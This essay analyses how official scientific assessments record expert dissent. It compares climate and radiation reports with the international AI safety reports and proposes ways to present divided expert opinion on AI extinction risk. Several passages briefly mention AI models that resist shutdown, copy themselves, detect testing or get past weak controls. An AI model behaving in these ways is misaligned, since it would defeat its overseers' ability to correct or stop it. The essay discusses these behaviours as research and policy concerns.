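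This history gives only partial support to the premise that governments treat a position in an official report as an approved basis for policy. Officials treated the report that way in July 2025 but had stopped by February 2026, either because they no longer dared to or because they no longer needed to. More importantly, the administration already had its policy and commissioned the report to support it. Opponents have challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes, and *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports a further suit over the procedure the agency followed.

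### Writing a report and appearing in one

The Department of Energy's report is also an imperfect guide to the AI reports, because scientists with a minority view wrote it. Scientists who write an official report decide which questions to ask, which studies to discuss and how much doubt to express. Scientists whose view is only described in somebody else's report control none of this, and its writers can add how many scientists hold the view, the objections to it, or their own verdict.

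An official report can reduce a position's standing by judging it unfavorably. Someone who had heard a technology executive predict that AI would soon destroy most jobs would probably take the forecast less seriously after reading in the interim AI Safety Report that it was "relatively fringe". An official report therefore does not give standing to every position it names. At most, readers will assume the writers found a position worth mentioning, which gives it a little standing if they say nothing else about it.

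The two kinds of report also mislead in different ways. On its own, the Department of Energy's report put a minority view ahead of the majority's, which is a worse distortion than false balance. False balance begins when somebody sets that report beside the National Academies' study and treats them as two expert opinions of equal worth. The two are also similar in length, at 141 and 135 pages. A minister who wants to appear even-handed can produce a split by pairing two reports in this way, even if neither report records one.

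People who think the risk is low might object that the AI reports resemble the Department of Energy's more than they seem to, because Yoshua Bengio, who is very worried about AI, chairs one series and co-chairs the other. His role is a fair reason to check how the reports treat his opponents' views, and the 2026 Safety Report does give those views too little space. But no single minister chose the people who worked on that report, and they included well-known sceptics. The British government also published an adviser's objection in the interim report itself, whereas the public learned what the Department of Energy's reviewers thought only because of a lawsuit.

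### Positions without their weight

The premise that a position gains unearned standing when a report omits its weight can't be true of every position at once. Suppose a report names *n* positions without weights and readers divide their belief evenly among them. A position that deserves *w* points out of 100 then gains

100/*n* − *w*

points. These gains add up to zero, so whatever one position gains, others lose. If three positions deserve 20, 30 and 50 points, the first gains about 13, the second gains about 3, and the third loses about 17. Leaving out the weights helps the positions with below-average support and harms the rest.

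False balance about climate change clearly benefits people who deny that humans are warming the planet, but it isn't clear which side it benefits in the debate over AI extinction risk. So many researchers did not reply to the 2023 survey that those who put the risk at 10% or more could be a minority or a majority. A reader who assumes an even split could therefore be giving them too much weight or too little.

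Only a position that a report leaves out is clearly disadvantaged. The 2026 Safety Report does not mention the view that the risk is too speculative to guide policy, so people who first learn about the debate there begin with no knowledge of that view.

Tying a view's standing to how many experts support it also leaves out the harm that could follow from wrongly ignoring it. Suppose 20% of the engineers who inspect a dam think it has a 50% chance of bursting this winter, and the other 80% see no danger. Someone who trusted all the engineers equally would put the chance at 10%, and most people living below the dam would want to leave. The worried minority therefore has a strong claim on the attention of anyone planning for the winter. A small group of experts who warn of extinction can have a similar claim, if their reasons survive scrutiny. A report can record their warning without exaggerating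 the evidence if it makes clear how few they are. Experts who think a danger is overstated can't use this argument, because wrongly ignoring them usually wastes money or delays a technology, and that harm, though it can be large, is seldom irreversible.

### How officials have used the AI reports

UN officials relied heavily on the Panel's Preliminary Report when they launched it in July 2026. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres looked to the Panel for an "authoritative reference point" and announced that its assessment would go to every government that morning. He concluded that a delay in agreeing on common rules for AI would leave governments and the public with less influence over where it leads.

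Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, went further. UN News' *‘The science is here’* quotes him as saying that realities such as AI's potential to widen inequality where institutions and skills are weak were "now on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". This comes close to saying that an official record settles what governments may rely on. "Independently verified" is too strong, because the Panel's members judge published studies and don't repeat them. But Gill was talking about a finding that few experts would dispute, so his remark does not show what happens when a contested finding is put on the record.

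Neither man cited expert disagreement about extinction or loss of control, and the Panel's Preliminary Report described none that they could have cited. If anything, that omission made it easier to announce that the science was settled enough to act on.

The Safety Reports do describe a disagreement about loss of control, so they are a better place to look for misuse. A minister could quote the 2026 edition's statement that expert opinion "varies greatly" to justify either waiting or preparing for the worst. Confirming that governments treat such passages as an approved basis for policy would require laws, hearings or ministerial statements that rely on them. The statements from the UN launch are not evidence of this, and they are a poor guide to national governments because they come from officials whose own organisation created the Panel.

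People can use a recorded disagreement to argue for action as well as for delay. Spencer hoped doubt would help the case for repeal, but Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, treat disagreement about AI as a reason to act. In their foreword to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues' *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the institute's survey of American national security practitioners, they write that the people closest to the technology can't agree on whether a loss of control would even be visible before it mattered. They want governments and companies to build enough independent capacity for testing AI systems to settle the disagreement, and they think AI companies have understated how much is unknown.

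This conclusion suits the survey's backer, the Future of Life Institute, just as the Department of Energy's report suited Wright. Whether people cite a disagreement as an argument for action or for delay seems to depend mostly on what they already want.

### Officials who did not wait for a report

Some of the strongest official statements about extinction were not based on either series of reports. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, warned the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI". As Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out, she was repeating a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had published that year. The interim Safety Report appeared eight months later. Von der Leyen therefore backed the high-risk position before any official assessment had mentioned it, and the statement she repeated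 contained no dissent.

A senior Pentagon official responded just as directly to the warnings of September 2026, calling them a "doom loop." Constantin reports that the official was answering employees of AI companies who had made their case on social media. One of them, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, had added that more senior staff were generally more concerned. This one official's reaction may not represent the government's considered policy, but it shows how easily an official can reject the high-risk position without first finding a disagreement in an assessment.

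Both cases show that a position can gain or lose official support without a report, but a report may still make a difference. Christy and Curry had testified to Congress 33 times between them, and Wright still wanted a report. An agency that repeals a rule has to defend its reasons in court, where a document with a department's name on it is more useful than a hearing transcript. Neither series of AI reports has that purpose, but a government could quote from either to defend an AI rule, or the repeal of one, in court.

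Recording a split among scientists therefore doesn't necessarily make it an official one, but officials who already favour a position can use a report to raise its standing. This is easiest when everyone who wrote the report agrees with them, and harder when the report includes the other side's reasons, because their opponents can then quote it too.

### Whether catastrophic framing locks policy in

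Bareis and colleagues worry instead that describing AI in catastrophic terms is already "creating political lock-in effects", meaning that early decisions based on fear of extinction will be hard to undo and will draw attention away from present harms. Besides von der Leyen's speech, they mention the European Commission's choice of Bengio in October 2024 to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and that would have required safety tests for some AI models.

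The European example is the most convincing. The code of practice defines loss of control, so a concern von der Leyen raised in a speech now appears in a regulatory document. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the six-month pause in AI training the Future of Life Institute demanded in 2023 never happened. Bareis and colleagues also suggest that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped put extinction risk at the centre of American policymaking. This is hard to believe of Andreessen, who has publicly ridiculed such fears, and it doesn't fit the Pentagon official's response.

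A review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk found many bold claims with little support and a habit of describing AI systems as though they were people. This is useful evidence about the quality of the papers, but the review did not measure how they or the wider debate affected policy, so it can't settle whether recording a split makes it official.

The split was public and already influencing politicians before the first official report came out in May 2024. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for its pause, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the Noema essay argued that the danger was an illusion, and thousands of researchers gave widely different answers in a survey. Anyone who blames the official reports for lock-in has to account for this order of events.

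This reply is right about where the split came from, but it doesn't rule out a later effect. The views of Wright's five authors had also been public for years before they became useful to the EPA. A report contributes to lock-in if it makes an existing policy harder to change, and a recorded split should usually make change easier. An official who wanted to relax a rule based on fear of losing control of AI could quote the 2026 Safety Report, in which some experts consider such scenarios implausible. A report that contained only the warning would not help that official. The same passage could also help someone abolish a rule that was needed.

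Even a strong scientific consensus does not guarantee that a policy will last. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding after sixteen years, although the evidence behind it had grown stronger throughout that time, according to the National Academies.

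## Ways to record dissent in proportion to its evidence

An editor who worries that describing a disagreement will mislead readers may leave the disputed material out. The IPCC did this with one question about sea level in 2007, and its critics think this made the report less informative.

### The ice sheets in the 2007 climate report

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100, mostly because of water expanding as it warms, melting glaciers and the gradual response of the ice sheets. The range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start sliding into the sea much faster. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, and new observations had shown parts of it changing far more quickly than the models predicted.

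Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, interviewed scientists who had worked on the problem. They concluded that the IPCC's authors had at least four options:

1. use the existing ice-sheet models and warn readers about their limits;
2. publish several rough estimates from simpler methods and discuss how credible each one was;
3. present their range as a probable minimum;
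4. assume that the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate, and make no attempt to forecast faster flow.

The authors chose the fourth option and added a caveat. The new range was narrower than the one in the 2001 report and its upper limit was lower, although scientists had just learned that they understood the ice less well than they thought. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had focused policymakers on the expected outcome and played down the extreme ones. Grist reprinted much of the article as *Climate change the limits of consensus*, including a complaint that the caveats in the full chapters were "often cryptic or lost entirely" in the summary for policymakers. IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* noted that Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports.

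Several of the IPCC's authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. The letter *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of misleading statements. The IPCC's authors had a good reason to reject the second option, because the rough estimates were new and had not been peer reviewed. But that does not explain why they rejected the third, which was to call 18 to 59 cm a probable minimum. This would have required no new science, and it would have warned a minister planning sea defences that the range was more likely to be too low than too high.

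The IPCC handled the problem better in its 2021 projections of sea level rise. It gave a likely range that reached about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions, then added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because scientists still understood the ice sheets poorly. It attached low confidence to the higher figure, so readers learned about the extreme possibility and how weak the support for it was.

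Brysse and colleagues see the ice-sheet decision as part of a pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. They think scientists worry more about raising a false alarm than about missing a real danger. In February 1992, for example, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman promised that NASA would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

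The pattern rests on a fairly small number of cases, and the IPCC's first report is a counterexample because it overestimated the warming that followed. Brysse and colleagues present their explanation as one plausible cause among several. The pattern also does not fit AI well, because the UN Panel's Preliminary Report left out the less dramatic view, that loss of control is implausible. An omission can favour either side, depending on who is writing and which errors they fear.

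### Plural advice and the policing of dissent

Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, made a broader case against forcing experts to agree in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in Nature. He argued that governments press their advisers for a single definitive answer even when the evidence supports several. One of his examples was a set of 63 peer-reviewed studies of the risks of energy technologies. Each study gave a fairly narrow range, so a minister who read only one would have been far too confident. Together, the studies disagreed too much to give policymakers a clear answer.

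Stirling wanted advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that it should set out the different conclusions that reasonable experts reach and the assumptions that lead to each. For example, an adviser might write that the risk from AI is low if companies keep people in charge of AI research, and much higher if AI systems take it over. The Bank of England does something similar when it publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. Investors can see whether a decision was unanimous or passed by one vote, and the bank has kept its authority.

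One objection to plural advice is that it gives a platform to people who manufacture doubt. A government could try to publish only honest dissent, but the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone can reliably identify it. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they examine the usual signs of harmful dissent, such as industry funding, bad faith and a failure to follow accepted standards. Plenty of good research has industry funding, outsiders can rarely prove bad faith, and scientists sometimes make progress by challenging accepted standards. A rule strict enough to stop people who manufacture doubt would also stop some critics who were right.

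De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think that blaming dissent for bad policy distracts from more important causes, such as the public's distrust of scientists and disagreements about values. The repeal of the American endangerment finding partly supports them, since the government went ahead without relying on its sceptical report. Their argument is weaker where a campaign has plainly deceived people, as the tobacco industry's did, but it is strong for AI extinction risk, because nobody can show which side has the weaker evidence and so nobody has grounds to decide whose dissent to exclude.

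*Scientific consensus-seeking*, a book chapter about the IPCC, mentions a related criticism from the political philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore, who think that consensus-based assessments can hide legitimate disagreement. These arguments are reasons to include dissent, but they don't require a report to give every view equal space, and they leave open how to show the weight of the dissent.

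### Separate scales for evidence and agreement

The IPCC's solution is calibrated language, a set of fixed terms with stated meanings. Under guidance it adopted in 2010, authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a confidence level, from very low to very high.

Rating evidence and agreement separately is useful because experts can agree without much evidence and disagree despite a lot of it. An argument that most researchers accept but nobody has tested would be rated as having high agreement and limited evidence. The claim that AI will cause human extinction would be rated as having low agreement and limited evidence, which is more informative than "experts disagree".

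When authors can estimate a probability, they use a second set of terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Readers often misjudge these terms. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probabilities they were meant to convey. People's answers were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Readers did better when the numbers appeared in the sentence beside the words. Any AI report that uses such terms could easily include the numbers in the same way.

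The scale is also too coarse at the bottom, which is a more serious problem for extinction risk. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 0.9% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. A 5% chance of extinction, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would count as "very unlikely", a phrase most people would find reassuring. For catastrophic risks, a report should give the number without the adjective.

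People can also mistake "low confidence" on the confidence scale for "probably false". Brysse and colleagues describe how the IPCC judged in 2007 that human activity had "more likely than not" contributed to stronger tropical cyclones, and later gave the same claim low confidence. The later wording described the quality of the evidence, but someone could read it as a retraction. "Low agreement" means that experts are divided, but it doesn't specify whether they split 50 to 50 or 80 to 20, or whether the dissenters think the estimate is too high or too low.

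### Signed minority statements

Some institutions let dissenting members publish a statement under their own names. At the European Food Safety Authority, members of a scientific panel can attach a minority opinion to the panel's conclusions. In 2009, the authority judged that two antibiotic-resistance genes in genetically modified plants were unlikely to harm people or the environment, and two members signed minority opinions. Readers can see how many people dissented, who they were and what they thought. The UN's AI Panel revealed much less when it explained that no member had to endorse every point.

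An American report on radiation shows what such statements can add and where they fail. In May 1979 the National Academy of Sciences released BEIR III, the third report from its committee on the cancer risk from low doses of radiation. It stopped distributing the report when it learned that a significant number of committee members thought the section on cancer did not reflect the full range of their opinions. A smaller group rewrote the section, and the National Research Council published the new version in 1980 as *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*. In an accompanying letter, the Academy's president, Philip Handler, wrote that the delay had avoided "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists".

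The committee had good data on high doses, largely from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, but very little on low ones. Members had to choose a curve that would carry the known risk down to doses where nobody could measure it. If *D* is the dose and *E* the number of extra cancers, they considered three:

- linear: *E* = *aD*
- quadratic: *E* = *bD*²
- linear-quadratic: *E* = *aD* + *bD*²

The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated risk at low doses. If everyone agrees on the risk at 100 rads (an old unit of dose), the risk at 10 rads is a tenth as large on the linear curve and a hundredth as large on the quadratic curve. On the linear-quadratic curve, it is about a seventeenth as large if the curve's two terms are equal at 116 rads, a dose that one member, Edward Webster, discusses in his comments. The committee warned that estimates at low doses depended more on the assumed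 curve than on the data.

Most members preferred the linear-quadratic curve. Edward Radford, the committee's chairman, refused to endorse the report because he thought the evidence supported the linear curve and therefore a higher risk. Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist at Columbia University, also refused, but he favoured the quadratic curve and a risk lower than any in the report. Because the Academy printed both statements, readers could see that the majority's estimate had critics on each side. Printing only one would have made the estimate look too low or too high, depending on which dissenter was left out.

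Handler's letter is a good example of conditional advice. He told the Environmental Protection Agency that it could use the linear estimates if society wanted to be cautious, or the linear-quadratic ones if it preferred the scientists' best judgement. Rossi had predicted this kind of use and disliked it. He feared that regulators would pick the highest estimate out of prudence, and he thought that overestimating the risk could damage medicine and energy policy. His fear is reasonable for AI too, since a government could use only whichever end of a range it likes.

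The statements also had weaknesses that a modern report could avoid. The Academy printed them without review or editing, which left readers to judge disputes that an independent statistician could have settled. For example, Rossi included a graph of cancer deaths that he had not corrected for age, and wrote that the correction would probably make little difference. Radford replied in his own statement that the age correction was major, because the survivors in Nagasaki were younger than those in Hiroshima.

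The length of a dissent didn't show how strong its case was either. Radford's statement is 28 pages long with its references, and Rossi's is six. The number of signatures also didn't show how many people disagreed. Only two of the 21 surviving members dissented formally, but Handler wrote that other members also thought the linear or quadratic curve gave better estimates. Webster published comments that were explicitly not a dissent, objecting that one of the report's methods gave a cancer risk about 13 times as high as the Japanese death records did, and two other members added their names to them.

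For an AI report, the remedy would be to have outside reviewers check the facts in each statement, set the same word limit for every statement, and report how many members share each view, whether or not they sign it. Dissenters should still have the final say over their own arguments, because the majority could otherwise edit out their objections.

### Asking for whole distributions

Minority statements record the views of people on the committee, who may be a poor sample of the field. Expert elicitation can include people outside the committee. The organisers choose experts by a stated rule, define the event and its deadline, and ask each person for a range as well as a best guess. Many versions, such as Delphi surveys, then let the experts revise their answers. Oppenheimer and colleagues pointed out that the IPCC could have used this method for the ice sheets when its models failed.

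The range matters because experts can be unsure individually as well as divided among themselves. For any quantity that a panel forecasts, such as the year in which AI reaches some level of ability, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each made up roughly half of the variance across all their questions about AI. If they had published only best guesses, they would have shown roughly half of the variance, and the spread of the forecasts would have looked about 30% narrower (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). Readers would have thought the experts were confident in their conflicting answers, when many were unsure of them.

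For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, a single probability already expresses how unsure someone is, but organisers can still ask how far that probability might move after another year of evidence. A government learns more from "5%, but I could easily go to 1% or 20%" than from "5%" alone, because the longer answer includes how much the person might revise the estimate.

Elicitation can also show why experts disagree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) broke down the differences between experts and found that they came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. A similar breakdown for extinction risk would help a government decide whether to fund better forecasts of AI's abilities or better studies of what happens once AI has them.

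The numbers are only as reliable as the surveys they come from, and experts may all be wrong together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* found that specialists and superforecasters both did substantially better than educated members of the public on the questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament that have resolved, but that both groups underestimated AI progress. Their judgement is therefore worth collecting, with a warning about this recent error.

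A report should print the whole distribution of answers, because averaging them would undo much of the benefit. It should also print the reasons for those answers. Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of reasons, far more than any minister could read, so somebody has to select and summarise them, and a careless summary could reintroduce false balance.

### Making opponents work together

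In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one on extinction and similar catastrophes, which ran for eight weeks in 2023 and led to a full report in 2024. The institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

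Their estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to arguments they heard during the project.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group in the discussion could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also had nearly the same expectations about capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

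The two groups gave similar estimates, 40% and 30%, for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. A report that said they saw no danger would therefore have been wrong.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to this kind of question to close only about 5% of the gap (1.2 of 22.7 points). Even so, it is a better answer to "what would change your judgement?" than any of the official AI reports has given. The sceptics generally distrusted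 long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The break-ins of July 2026 are a partial test of this, and somebody should ask the same 22 people whether their estimates have changed.

The institute's summary suggested that the worried group was more willing to trust arguments with many steps. A commenter reasonably replied that this counts as a general difference in outlook only if the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, and that otherwise they may simply be defending a conclusion they already like. The study covered only one subject, so it can't show which explanation is right.

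An assessment that borrows the method should not use the number of participants on each side to estimate how many experts hold each view. The institute chose 11 people for each side so that the discussion would be even, and a journalist who reported that "experts split 11 to 11" would be creating false balance. The worried participants also came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The study is still good evidence about why some thoughtful people disagree.

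### Agreeing on research instead of odds

Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Casper and Mindermann (2026) helped to lead, records this kind of agreement. Its writers drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, then sent it to a steering committee and the participants in a May 2026 conference in Singapore. They revised it several times in response to comments, aiming to keep the points most people agreed on. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

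The executive summary contains no probability of extinction. On loss of control, the contributors ask for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, clear red lines on abilities that would undermine human control, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both want all three. They may expect the tests to show different levels of danger, but neither has to change their estimate before the research starts.

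This makes the approach attractive to competing governments, and the contributors point out that the rivals Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The approach also produces the evidence that the other methods lack. A distribution of expert opinions is only as reliable as the information the experts have, and better tests would improve that information.

The list of agreed priorities is the weakest of these methods for recording dissent, though, because it sets disagreements aside. It doesn't show how many contributors expect a catastrophe, or whether anyone objected to a priority that stayed in. A long list is also easy to agree on. Two people can endorse it even if one would spend nearly all the money on preventing loss of control and the other would spend it on preventing cyberattacks and protecting children, which the list also covers. If the organisers had asked each contributor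 to divide 100 points among the priorities, they could have published the disagreement along with the consensus.

The contributors are also self-selected, since people who attend a conference on AI safety probably value safety research more than most AI researchers do. Bengio sits on the steering committee, so this is a third international document on AI risk in which he has a leading role. A government could reasonably use the Singapore list to decide what to fund, but it would need another document to learn how divided the experts are.

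### Forty experts described in four ways

An invented example shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose a panel asks 40 experts for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and receives these answers, none of them exactly on a boundary:

| Estimate | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 8 | 20% |
| 0.1% to 5% | 18 | 45% |
| 5% to 20% | 10 | 25% |
| Above 20% | 4 | 10% |

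"Experts disagree about the risk of extinction" is short and accurate, but it omits the size of each group and the question the experts answered. A reader who assumes an even split will be wrong, and the size of the error depends on which risk estimate divides the two groups. If the dividing line is 5%, the split is 26 to 14 and the reader is off by 15 percentage points; if it is 20%, the split is 36 to 4 and the reader is off by 40.

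A more careful writer might name three positions: "Some experts consider the risk negligible, others consider it modest, and others consider it high." This sounds more informative, and it resembles the wording of the 2024 Safety Report. But a reader who assumes three equal camps gives each of them a third, when the real shares are 20%, 70% and 10%. By the measure used earlier for false balance, with the number of experts standing in for the evidence, the gap is

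½ × (|33.3 − 20| + |33.3 − 70| + |33.3 − 10|) ≈ 36.7 points

The experts with the lowest estimates gain about 13 points and those with the highest gain about 23, so the high group looks more than three times its real size. The middle group loses more than half its weight. False balance can help both extremes at once, as it does here at the expense of the 28 people between them.

The third version prints the distribution: "Eight of the 40 experts put the risk below 0.1%, 18 between 0.1% and 5%, 10 between 5% and 20%, and four above 20%." Readers can see that the median lies between 0.1% and 5%. The bands don't show exact answers, so readers can only tell that the mean lies between about 3.3% (if everyone was at the bottom of their band) and 17.3% (if everyone was at the top). Headline writers could still choose between "65% of experts put extinction risk below 5%" and "80% of experts see at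 least a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction", and both would be true.

This version leaves out why the experts gave those answers. The four highest estimates might come from people who have run experiments on models that resist shutdown, or from four colleagues who share an office and rely on the same argument. The reader also can't tell how the panel chose the 40 experts or how many others refused to take part.

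The fourth version adds the reasons and the evidence. In the same invented case, it might read:

> The panel invited 60 researchers to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and 40 replied. Eight put it below 0.1%, 18 between 0.1% and 5%, 10 between 5% and 20%, and four above 20%. Those with the lowest estimates mostly argued that extinction would take many steps, which people could interrupt. Those with the highest mostly argued that nobody knows how to control systems more capable than people. Experiments and real incidents show that current models sometimes get past weak controls. No experiment has tested whether a far more capable system could get past strong ones, or could kill everyone if it did. The evidence is limited and agreement is low. Twenty-seven of the 40 said they would at least double their estimate if a model copied itself to outside computers and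 resisted removal for a month.

At about 140 words, this would fit into an executive summary. It names both ends of the debate without making either look typical, and it gives readers an event to watch for. But "mostly" leaves out the experts who had other reasons, and the 20 people who didn't reply might have changed the results. The writer also had to choose which two arguments to mention, and readers can't check that choice without the full answers. The panel should publish those separately, with names removed if the experts prefer.

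Even this version reports what 40 people think, and their opinions could be much less informative than the number suggests. If the errors in their estimates have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* experts are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 40 experts and a correlation of 0.3, which is easy to imagine among people who read the same papers, the result is 40 / 12.7, or roughly three. Adding another 40 experts from the same background would barely raise it. A new kind of evidence, such as a test of whether strong controls hold against a more capable model, could be worth more than all of them.

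For that reason the panel should record what each expert's estimate depends on and repeat the exercise with the same people. If the estimates then rise from one edition to the next, a government can find out whether the experts were responding to a test result or only to news coverage.
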